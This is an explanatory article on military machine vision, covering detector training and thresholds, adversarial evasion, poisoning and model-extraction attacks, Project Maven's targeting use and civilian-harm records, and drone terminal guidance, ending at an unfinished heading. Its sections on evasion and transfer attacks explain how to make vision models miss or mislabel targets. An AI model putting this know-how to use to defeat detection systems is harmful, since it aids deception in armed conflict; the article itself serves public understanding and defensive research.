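# Military research into fooling and protecting machine vision

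## How a vision system recognises a target and how it can be misled

Machine vision is software that takes an image and reports what is in it. Armed forces use it to search drone and satellite footage, to propose targets and to steer some drones. Military researchers use the term "automatic target recognition" for using software to pick out and label military objects in data from ordinary cameras, heat-sensing cameras or radar. Defence agencies also pay researchers to break such software, to learn how an opponent could deceive, corrupt or steal a vision system and how its owners could make that harder. Nearly every method of attack or defence depends on how the software arrives at an answer.

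### Training on labelled images

The central component is a detector, a model that finds objects in an image. It takes in pixel values and processes them in many steps, at each of which it multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes them on. It outputs a box for each object it finds, with a label such as "vehicle" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A typical detector has millions of weights, and programmers don't set them by hand.

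Training sets the detector's weights. People first draw a box round every object of interest in a large collection of images and name each object. The training program runs the detector on those images and measures how far its boxes, labels and scores are from the human annotations, a quantity called the loss. For each weight, it works out whether a slightly larger or smaller value would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this process many thousands of times. The resulting weights respond to regularities in pixels. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, gives the example of a stop sign, for which those regularities are large areas of red and the shapes of four letters. The weights do not represent what a stop sign is for, or that a muddy one still counts.

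Labelled military images are scarce, so developers often start from a detector that someone else has trained on everyday photographs and train it further on a smaller collection closer to the intended use, a step called fine-tuning. A common choice for the initial training is MS COCO, a public collection of 328,000 images with 2.5 million labelled objects in 91 classes, including cars, people and suitcases.

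### Scores, missed targets and false alarms

A detector usually proposes far more boxes than there are objects, most of them with low scores. The user therefore fixes a confidence threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. Two kinds of mistake can remain. A missed target is an object that is present but has no surviving detection. A false alarm is a surviving detection with no such object behind it. Engineers count both with two ratios:

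recall = correct detections ÷ all objects present

precision = correct detections ÷ all surviving detections

The rate of missed targets is 1 minus recall. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases missed targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Published figures for apple detection illustrate this, and the same arithmetic applies to tanks. In *A Comparative Study of Modern Object Detectors for Robust Apple Detection* (2026), one detector with its threshold at 0.05 found 97% of the apples in the test images but also produced 5,061 false alarms, so only 22% of its detections were correct. *CAppleNet* (2026) reports results at higher thresholds for a different detector, which locates the stem and base of apples on a sorting line. At a threshold of 0.60, 96% of its detections were correct, but it found only 80% of the stems and bases. At 0.70 it found 69%.

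The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. The sorting-line engineers settled on 0.15 because a missed stem spoils the sorting decision, which is worse for them than an occasional false alarm. An intelligence analyst who checks every detection by eye might reason the same way. Someone who must decide whether a weapon may act on a detection has much stronger grounds for a high threshold, although the system will then miss more targets.

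Lowering the threshold also has a limit. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) treats separately the objects for which a detector returns nothing or a score under 0.1, because no later adjustment of the threshold will recover them. An attacker who wants to hide an object would want it to fall into this group.

To compare detectors, researchers vary the threshold across its full range, plot precision against recall and condense the curve into one figure called average precision, where 100% is perfect. Users of a fielded system must instead choose one threshold, and *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) starts from this practical difference. A good average precision therefore does not show how many targets a system will miss at the threshold its users choose.

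### Ordinary error, unfamiliar input and deliberate attack

A detector can make an ordinary error on the kind of image it was trained for, because the object is small, blurred or half hidden by a tree. It can also fail because the input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training examples, such as a scene with snow where the training images had grass, or a vehicle type that they did not include. Or it can fail because somebody arranged the input to make it fail. The three kinds of failure may look identical to an operator, but they need different measurements and different remedies.

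Unfamiliar input can cause far more mistakes than ordinary error does on familiar input. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained models to name the vehicle in a small radar image. On a newer public collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, the model was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the scenes used in training, but only 22.8% of the time on scenes not used in training. The vehicle types were the same in both tests, and no one was trying to deceive the model.

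Part of the reason is the background. For over 25 years researchers have tested their models on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and Shaya's model scored 99.1% on its standard test. He then blanked out the middle of every picture, including the vehicle, and trained and tested the model again. Accuracy was still 73.3%, where guessing would give 10%. The ground around each vehicle was often enough to identify it, because the training and test pictures shared the same ground. On the newer collection's unfamiliar scenes, removing the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%.

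Viewing angle also affected accuracy. Average accuracy was 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training set, and 26% when the gap was 45 degrees. When most vehicle types had training images at the new angle but a few did not, the models assigned most pictures of those few to the other types. A system may therefore label an unfamiliar object as a familiar one instead of giving it a low score or no label. These results come from one author, who repeated every run three times and published the code. Each picture was cropped and contained a vehicle, which made the task easier than searching a landscape.

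There is less evidence on actual military detectors, and it doesn't separate the causes of failure. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), by a group from European defence firms and research institutes, tested eight families of detector that had only civilian training. The private test set contained 3,316 video frames from France and Norway, showing people, civilian vehicles and armour such as the T-72 tank. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. Results were worst for objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels filmed from the air, and no detector scored above 10% on these under a stricter version of the measure. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results for aerial views but worsened them for ground views.

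That is a poor result, and the group concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Some of the shortfall comes from the scoring rules. In some frames the human label included the gun barrel and the detector's box did not, so the detector was marked down even though it had found the tank. Tiny objects are hard for any detector (ordinary error), and images of tanks in snow are unlike holiday photographs (unfamiliar input). All the aerial film came from France and all the ground-level film from Norway, so the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place.

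A deliberate attack differs from both because an opponent chooses the input. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cites a well-known case in which researchers altered a stop sign so that a driving model classified it as a 45 mph limit, though a person would still read it correctly. Average accuracy on a test set is of very little use to a buyer in judging this risk, because it measures performance on typical images and an attacker searches for the worst one. Such inputs hardly ever occur by chance. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute thought this was almost certainly no reassurance in defence, where the other side has the time and motive to construct them.

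The categories overlap, since most attacks also produce images unlike anything in the training set. According to the Belfer Center, the weakness exists because a finite set of training images cannot cover the unlimited ways someone might alter an object. More data from more places should reduce ordinary error and make fewer scenes unfamiliar, but it helps less against an opponent who studies the improved model and devises a new attack.

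### The evasion attack as a search

An evasion attack is a change to what the sensor sees, made so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. Stated as mathematics, it is a search problem. Let *x* be the image as a list of pixel values, *y* the true label, *s*(*x*, *y*) the score that the model gives to that label, and *δ* the change. The attacker wants to

minimise *s*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to the size of *δ* being at most *ε*

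The bound *ε* represents the practical limits on changing the image. Without it, an attacker could replace the picture of a tank with a picture of a field. In digital experiments, *ε* often limits how much any one pixel may change, so that a person notices nothing. Outdoors, the limits include how much of a vehicle one can cover and with what, and the change has to survive distance, weather and the camera, a problem studied in research on printed patterns. An attacker who wants false alarms instead of concealment searches for a change that raises the score for an object that is not there. Repeated false alarms can also persuade operators to switch a system off, an aim that the Belfer Center lists alongside hiding things and causing damage.

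Why should a small change achieve much? A toy model makes it plain. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.01, which is two or three brightness steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. To lower the score, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0.

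If the changes are the same size but the direction of each is random, about half push the score up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The typical shift is 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000, or 0.01, a hundred times smaller than if they all pushed the same way. This is why a model can work well with a grainy camera and still fail against an attack that looks no worse to the eye.

The usual way to turn such a score, s, into a confidence between 0 and 1 is the logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0.6 for the unaltered image gives a confidence of about 65%. If the attack lowers the score to −0.4, the confidence falls to about 40%. With a confidence threshold of 50%, the software then discards the detection, and the target no longer appears on the screen.

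| Change to each pixel | Shift in score | Score | Confidence | Result at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.6 | 65% | Detected |
| 0.01, random direction | about ±0.01 | about 0.6 | about 65% | Detected |
| 0.01, worst direction | −1.0 | −0.4 | 40% | Missed |
| 0.02, worst direction | −2.0 | −1.4 | 20% | Missed |

An operator could recover the target in the third row by lowering the threshold to 35%, but would get more false alarms. An attacker can counter this by pushing the score further down. Biggio, Corona and colleagues pointed out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017) that a small adjustment of the threshold can easily catch an input that only just evades detection. They therefore had their simulated attacker lower the score as far as the limit on changes to the input allowed. They mainly attacked a filter for malicious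 PDF files.

The idea appeared earlier in spam filtering, where researchers described evasion of simple linear filters in 2004. It reached image recognition when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes people could hardly perceive made image-recognition networks give wrong labels. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Their comparison with random noise, on pictures of handwritten digits, supports the toy calculation. Computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label.

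The weighted-sum explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered by up to 0.25 per pixel, which people could still read. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakened that argument. It traced how real networks behave between an image and its altered copy, and found that the path crossed many linear pieces, where the explanation assumes only one. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for a linear model but only a guide for a deep one. It is not disputed that the attacks work on deep networks, but the reason is less settled.

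### Families of attack and levels of access

Evasion changes only a model's input, whereas poisoning and model extraction target the model itself. Poisoning means tampering with training data, before the system is fielded, so that the resulting model makes errors. In one variant, the fault stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears. Model extraction means obtaining or copying a model from captured hardware, by intrusion, or from its outputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks in much the same way, by the stage at which they happen and the attacker's goal. It treats model extraction as a privacy attack and excludes ordinary inaccuracy because that requires no adversary.

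Extraction does no damage by itself, but it has military value mostly because it makes evasion easier. The difficulty of evasion depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box case, the attacker can see inside the model, including its weights, and can calculate for each pixel which direction of change lowers the score, as in the toy example. Defenders run white-box tests because they show the worst case.

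In the black-box case, the attacker can at most observe the model's outputs. If these include scores, the attacker can alter an image slightly, check whether the score drops, and so estimate which changes will mislead the model. If the model returns only the final label, the search is harder but still possible. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and they describe black-box attacks as the most practical. That is true for a commercial service that accepts images from anyone. An army can seldom send 1,000 queries to an opponent's drone, so laboratory query counts probably make these attacks look easier than they would be in war.

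The attacker is left with transfer, the success of an attack on a model or in a setting other than the one it was computed for. He trains a stand-in on similar data, makes a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the result carries over to the real model. Biggio and colleagues described this method in their limited-knowledge scenario. They noted that the search can wander into regions without training examples, where the stand-in is a poor guide to the real model. Szegedy and colleagues found that their altered digits transferred very unevenly. Images computed against one linear model caused 87% errors in another that differed only in a training setting, but images computed against a linear model caused only 2% errors in a network with two hidden layers. Alhajjar writes that an Army Cyber Institute team has shown transfer between models in many instances, but he gives no rates. An attacker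 who relies on transfer usually cannot test the attack on the real system before using it, which is a good reason to want a captured copy.

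## Machine vision in intelligence and targeting

Militaries use machine vision mainly in intelligence centres, to search for targets, and in attack drones, to steer them. Most of the public evidence on accuracy and civilian harm concerns the intelligence centres, particularly the American programme Project Maven.

### Project Maven from 2017 to 2026

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. In April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team to deal with the military's backlog. Its core function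 was to find and label objects in images and video, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the US policy institute SCSP.

Google was an early technology partner. In 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed an open letter against the work and several engineers resigned, according to a Newsmax explainer. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, a restriction it has since lifted. Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industrial partner.

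Maven's vision models arrived in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which takes the date from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In a 2020 exercise, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps became the first American soldiers to hit a tank that an AI program had located and identified, according to a Bloomberg report that OODA Loop quotes. By early 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was using Maven's models to find rocket launchers in Yemen and vessels in the Red Sea.

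"Maven" now refers to both the whole programme, including the vision models that perform automatic target recognition, and the Maven Smart System, a software platform built by Palantir. The platform shows the models' detections on a map beside other data and lets users order a strike. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS puts the 2026 figure at roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, ordered that the platform become a "program of record", a formally approved purchase with a place in the Pentagon's budget. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October 2026. Britain announced a comparable project, ASGARD, in October 2024, according to *Killing By Code*, by the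 campaign group Drone Wars.

The US military used Maven widely in the 2026 war with Iran. CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Terrill cites officials who counted more than 2,000 in the first 96. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) links to Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. "Supported" could mean that a detector found the target, or only that a planner looked up its position on the map. These figures measure how widely the military used the platform, not how many targets machine vision found.

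### From the image to the strike

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Euro-Gulf Information Centre's *A Remodelled War at Scale* describes some form of automation at each step, but machine vision matters most at the start.

People first decide where to send drones and satellites and what to film. Maven takes in ordinary video as well as infrared and radar images, which help it see through cloud. Central Command's version of the platform used 179 data sources in 2024, many of which contain no pictures.

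The vision models then search the images, drawing a yellow box round each potential target. They can also register changes such as a build-up of equipment at a new base. An analyst checks each box and confirms or rejects its label. This check can catch false alarms, which all appear on the screen, but it catches few missed targets, because finding them would mean going through the footage without boxes, the work the software was meant to save. The confidence threshold therefore largely determines which footage analysts never look at.

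In the next step, fusion, the platform combines a detection with other evidence, such as intercepted signals, mobile phone locations and social media posts. Its map also outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue. Information about which buildings are schools has to come from records that somebody keeps current, not from a vision model. Fusion can correct a detector's error, but it can also add new ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case, with no mention of a camera, in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran.

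A user who considers a detection worth attacking nominates it as a target. The platform lists aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, and a recommendation algorithm ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike, using the positions and capabilities of the user's own forces. Before the platform existed, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley.

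A commander then approves or refuses the strike, and has duties under the law of war when making that choice. The US military maintains that commanders always make the final call, but the steps before it have become much faster in its exercises. When the 18th Airborne Corps first tried the method in late 2020, passing a target to a Marine missile unit took more than 12 hours. Republic World's *US Army’s Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* reports that it later took under a minute. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps then set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

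Sources disagree about how useful a check made at that speed is. CSIS holds that the platform speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for correctness. Manson said in a 2026 interview with GZERO Media that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process accelerates. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of military AI, argues in an interview about the institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people tend to accept an algorithm's recommendation without corroborating it. A controlled comparison would do more to settle the question by giving analysts a known number of wrong detections at different speeds and counting how many they rejected.

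After the strike, drones film the site again. Software can compare the new images with the old ones, but people judge whether the weapon hit its target and whether it harmed civilians. The judgement about civilian harm is the weakest part of the process, and in Somalia official and independent counts differ widely.

### Language models on top of the detectors

Maven began with only vision models and later added large language models, which process and produce text. In November 2024, Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Users can now question the platform in ordinary language, and the model can summarise thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Anthropic's place in the system is uncertain. In 2026 it refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled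 it a supply chain risk, a label Anthropic is challenging in court.

A detector analyzing an image can miss a camouflaged launcher. A language model that works from the detector's list of detections will then omit the launcher from its summary, even if the summary reads fluently. An evasion attack on the detector can therefore distort the language model's answer without altering the language model itself.

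Manson told GZERO Media that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. An anonymous official quoted in her book also credits language models with a fivefold gain in speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Manson reported both figures, so they do not independently confirm each other, and neither measures how many of the targets were valid.

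### How accurate Maven's detectors have been

Few accuracy figures for Maven are public, and those that are were reported by journalists. The earliest comes from a Defense One report, repeated in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. According to Manson's book, as cited in Shabibi's article and summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the first models' accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. The only direct comparison with people appears in Bloomberg's 2024 reporting, which the education company DeepLearning.AI summarised in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*.

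| Conditions | Maven | Human analysts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week into the first combat trials; people, vehicles, buildings | about 80% | not given | Trajectory Magazine |
| First-generation models, new terrain, uncertain conditions | below 30%, at times below 10% | not given | Bot Mutiny |
| Tests with the 18th Airborne Corps, published in 2024 | about 60% | 84% | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

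The gap between the first two rows is about what one would expect from a change of scene. The performance of Shaya's radar models fell just as steeply on unfamiliar scenes. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and the 2024 reporting also describes a lower success rate outside them.

"Accuracy" in these reports could mean several things. The 60% and 84% figures look like recall, which does not count false alarms. The reports also give no confidence threshold. The 2024 tests do not describe the models that the US used in Iran, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how those models performed.

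The comparison with analysts still shows that the order of work matters. Suppose that the software finds 60% of objects, that analysts recognise 84% of the objects they look at, and that their errors are unrelated. If analysts examine only what the software has flagged, together they find 0.60 × 0.84, or about 50%. If analysts also search all the footage, together they miss 0.40 × 0.16, or about 6%, and find 94%. In practice, both are likely to miss the same small or half-hidden objects, so the 50% would be somewhat higher and the 94% somewhat lower. Searching all the footage also requires all the analysts whom Maven was supposed to relieve.

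The case for using machine vision software rests on its ability to search footage that nobody would otherwise watch. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy at West Point, similarly says that algorithms can identify objects at a larger scale than people can, though not necessarily more accurately. For example, a detector that finds 60% of the launchers in unwatched video still finds launchers that analysts would have missed.

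Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes how soldiers in the late 2020 exercise used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on their own base. The detection counted as correct in the exercise, but in a war it could lead an attacker to waste a missile.

### Why a wide search returns mostly false detections

Even a detector much more accurate than Maven's can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. In a hypothetical search, an area contains 100,000 objects, 50 of them missile launchers. A detector that finds 90% of the launchers and mistakes 0.1% of the other objects for launchers would flag 45 launchers and about 100 other objects.

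- True detections: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False detections: 0.001 × 99,950 ≈ 100
- Share of detections that are true: 45 ÷ (45 + 100) ≈ 31%

That share is the precision of the search. Although the detector errs on only one ordinary object in a thousand, more than two in three detections are wrong because there are about 2,000 ordinary objects for every launcher. The software is still useful because it cuts 100,000 objects to 145. At one minute each, an analyst could check those in under two and a half hours, compared with about 1,670 hours for the whole set.

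If the owners of the launchers disguise them and halve the share that the detector finds, to 45%, true detections fall to between 22 and 23, while false ones stay at about 100. About 18% of detections are then true. Decoys could lower precision nearly as much. If the owners instead set out 100 dummy launchers and the detector reports 90 of them, 45 of the 235 detections are true, or 19%.

| Search | True detections | False detections | Share true | Launchers missed |
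|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 45 | about 100 | 31% | 5 |
| Disguise halves the share found | about 22.5 | about 100 | 18% | about 27.5 |
| 100 decoys, 90 of them detected | 45 | about 190 | 19% | 5 |
| No deception, only 1,000 objects searched | 45 | about 1 | 98% | 5 |

Disguise and decoys do different damage, even though precision is almost equal in both cases. Disguise leaves more than half the launchers undetected, and checking the detections cannot find them. Decoys leave the real launchers on the list but take up analysts' time and possibly weapons. An analyst under pressure may also get used to rejecting detections and reject a real launcher.

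The last row shows how fusion can help. If other intelligence narrows the search to 1,000 objects without losing any launchers, the same detector produces about one false detection instead of 100. An accuracy figure for a targeting system therefore means little without the number of objects searched and the number of targets among them.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action, and the news site The Intercept looked for Maven's effect in casualty records. Shabibi wrote the analysis, which also appeared as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before December 2017, when according to Manson the models arrived at Baledogle airbase, with those in the two years after.

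According to Bot Mutiny's summary, strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that led to reports of civilians killed or injured rose from about 1 in 7 before the dividing line to more than 1 in 5 after it.

Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 in the first period to 0.52 in the second. At the earlier rate, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 or so to the higher toll per strike. The numbers are small enough that a few very deadly strikes could change the latter estimate considerably.

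Maven could have contributed to both. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up attacks, and Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes fits that purpose. But other changes came at almost the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted stricter rules from the Obama years. Shabibi adds that officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes and that the military relied more on private contractors. The looser rules also applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the stricter rules from the looser ones.

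The larger obstacle is that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in a large enough sample of cases. He concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair response to advocates who claim such a benefit, but the data could hardly have revealed one. If the models contributed to only a few of the 153 strikes, even a large improvement in those few would be hard to detect in the total. The very low accuracy figures for new terrain are also hard to apply to Somalia, because the first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

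Palantir answered Shabibi's questions with a general statement that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. US Africa Command, which runs the operations in Somalia, has long disputed the scale of civilian harm there. In 2020 it acknowledged two deaths since 2007, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later gave an official total of five deaths and an Airwars estimate of 91 to 167.

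Different standards of proof explain some of that gap. Airwars counts deaths reported by local sources if it grades the reporting as at least fair. Africa Command accepts a death only if the preponderance of evidence points to a US strike. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* describes how the command applied that standard to 10 to 12 reported deaths in November 2025. The command did not say whether its staff had interviewed witnesses or relatives. A strict standard with little inquiry on the ground will miss real deaths, while local reports can attribute a death to the wrong force. Engineers therefore lack a reliable record of wrongful strikes that would show how often a detector's error led to one.

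### Vision errors, old records and human decisions

Investigators can learn more from individual strikes than from totals if they establish what the software displayed and what people did next. The best-described case is the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi at Barisha in Syria. While most US surveillance was trained on his compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A farm worker named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he had been riding home with two friends, that both died, and that he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

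According to Barakat, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was treating it as hostile. That judgement depends on who was inside and what they intended, which a box labelled "vehicle" cannot show. The detector still contributed to the mistake, because without it the commander might never have known about the vehicle. A detector with better recall finds more objects, which gives people more opportunities to misjudge them.

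The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), an investigation with Airwars, reports that an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. It names him as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes in which, according to an official, AI helped identify targets. Drone Wars reports that the US accepted that a civilian had died. The official's statement covered the series as a whole and does not establish that a vision model picked the target in the strike that killed al-Rawi.

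Even less information is public about the war with Iran. Newsmax, citing media reports, describes a strike in the first 24 hours on a school in a building that had previously been part of a military complex. Iran said the attack killed 168 children. Because the building once had a military use, an outdated record is a plausible cause. A detector can find a building from above, but a change in its use may alter little that a camera can see. This is an inference, since the account identifies no cause and the Pentagon has not commented on how Maven performed. An outdated record would not rule out human error, because somebody had to approve the target and could have asked for recent images.

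More training images would help prevent strikes in which a detector mistakes a bus for a launcher, but they would not have helped Barakat or a school that a database still listed as a barracks.

### Drones that complete an attack on their own

A small attack drone has far fewer checks between picture and strike. Its pilot steers by live video sent over a radio link, which often fails near the end of the flight because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, or because the defenders jam it. Terminal guidance software completes the attack without the link, and both sides in Ukraine use it.

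In the usual version, the pilot selects an object on the screen. The software stores the appearance of that part of the picture and searches each new frame for the best match near the object's last position. It measures how far the match has drifted from the drone's line of flight, and the flight controls turn the drone to reduce the difference. The cycle repeats many times a second until impact.

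Weapons tracked targets by their appearance long before modern detectors existed. The US Navy used a television-guided glide bomb, Walleye, in Vietnam in 1967. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile locks its seeker on to a heat image before firing. Such a tracker does not need to identify the object. It can follow a tank or a patch of wall equally well as long as the object looks distinct from its surroundings, but smoke or a similar object nearby may pull it off the target.

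Developers can add a detector to the tracker to propose objects for the pilot to choose from, or to find the target again after a tree has hidden it. The detector can also select a target with no pilot involved, in which case nobody approves the particular object that the drone hits. Detectors have the weaknesses of trained models, and the conditions on a drone are hard. The computer has to be light, and cheap enough to lose with the drone. When the drone locks on from far away, the object is only a few pixels across, and in tests by Liezenga and colleagues, civilian-trained detectors did worst on small objects filmed from the air.

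The pilot decides to attack when locking onto the target. If the link then fails, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car drives up or the target turns out, at close range, to be a wreck. With Maven, an analyst can at least ask for another image before anyone fires.

A launcher crew that wants to stay off Maven's map has to evade repeated passes by several kinds of sensor, perhaps for weeks. A truck driver under attack by a drone only has to disrupt its lock for a few seconds, which may be why crews in Ukraine have tried painting stripes on their trucks. This gets harder as the drone approaches, because the truck grows larger in every frame.

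## Why defence agencies fund this research

A defence agency may fund research on attacks against machine vision to protect its own systems, to find out how far it can trust a product before buying it, to anticipate an opponent's deception, or to defeat an opponent's detectors. Much of the public evidence about these motives concerns one American programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which DARPA announced in 2019 and ended in 2024. Its manager, Bruce Draper, said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 interview *How to secure AI systems* that it was the largest project of its kind he knew of.

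### Protecting a force's own systems

Of the defence agencies, DARPA most often cites the risk that an opponent will fool military AI. In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of its Information Innovation Office, said that someone who knows a vision model can compute a sticker that makes the model miss a tank or label it a school bus. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* say deception could also let an opponent take control of autonomous systems or change the conclusions of decision-support software.

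DARPA wanted GARD to protect far more than weapons. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), excluded attacks on military or other government systems and any extension to military datasets, so any benefit to a military detector depended on another office adapting the results. Draper's main example in the 2023 interview was a city full of self-driving cars, where an opponent could cause crashes and block the streets without touching a military target. He also argued that safe American software is of little use if it is connected to an ally's software that is vulnerable.

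### Knowing how far to trust a product

Armed forces buy much of their software from companies and can't judge its resistance to attack from average accuracy alone. In *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Draper described the buyer's problem as "how do you know if it’s safe?" The article also reported a NATO official's warning that Western militaries risk unforeseen consequences when they adopt AI made for the commercial sector.

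The Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in 2022 to speed up the use of AI. The office says its testing work is meant to give commanders, buyers, taxpayers and allies "justified confidence". Its slides, *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), list the obstacles: testers with little knowledge of AI, tools that are hard to use across many missions, and a lack of tools for realistic conditions. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies asked industry for a common "evaluation harness", software that connects to any vendor's model and runs standard tests on it. The programme is called MYSTIC DEPOT, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). Its requirements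 include adversarial tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*.

Staffing decisions, however, suggest that the Pentagon may be giving trust less priority. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the US government's audit agency, GAO, reports that in May 2025 the secretary of defence ordered the office that oversees operational testing of weapons to drop functions not required by law and cut civilian staff. DefenseScoop reported that CDAO also lost its chief technology officer's organisation, several senior leaders and other technical employees. The cuts don't prove that the Pentagon has stopped caring about trust, since better software can replace some testers. But CDAO had named inexperienced testers as a main obstacle, and losing experienced people is unlikely to help.

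### Anticipating an opponent's deception

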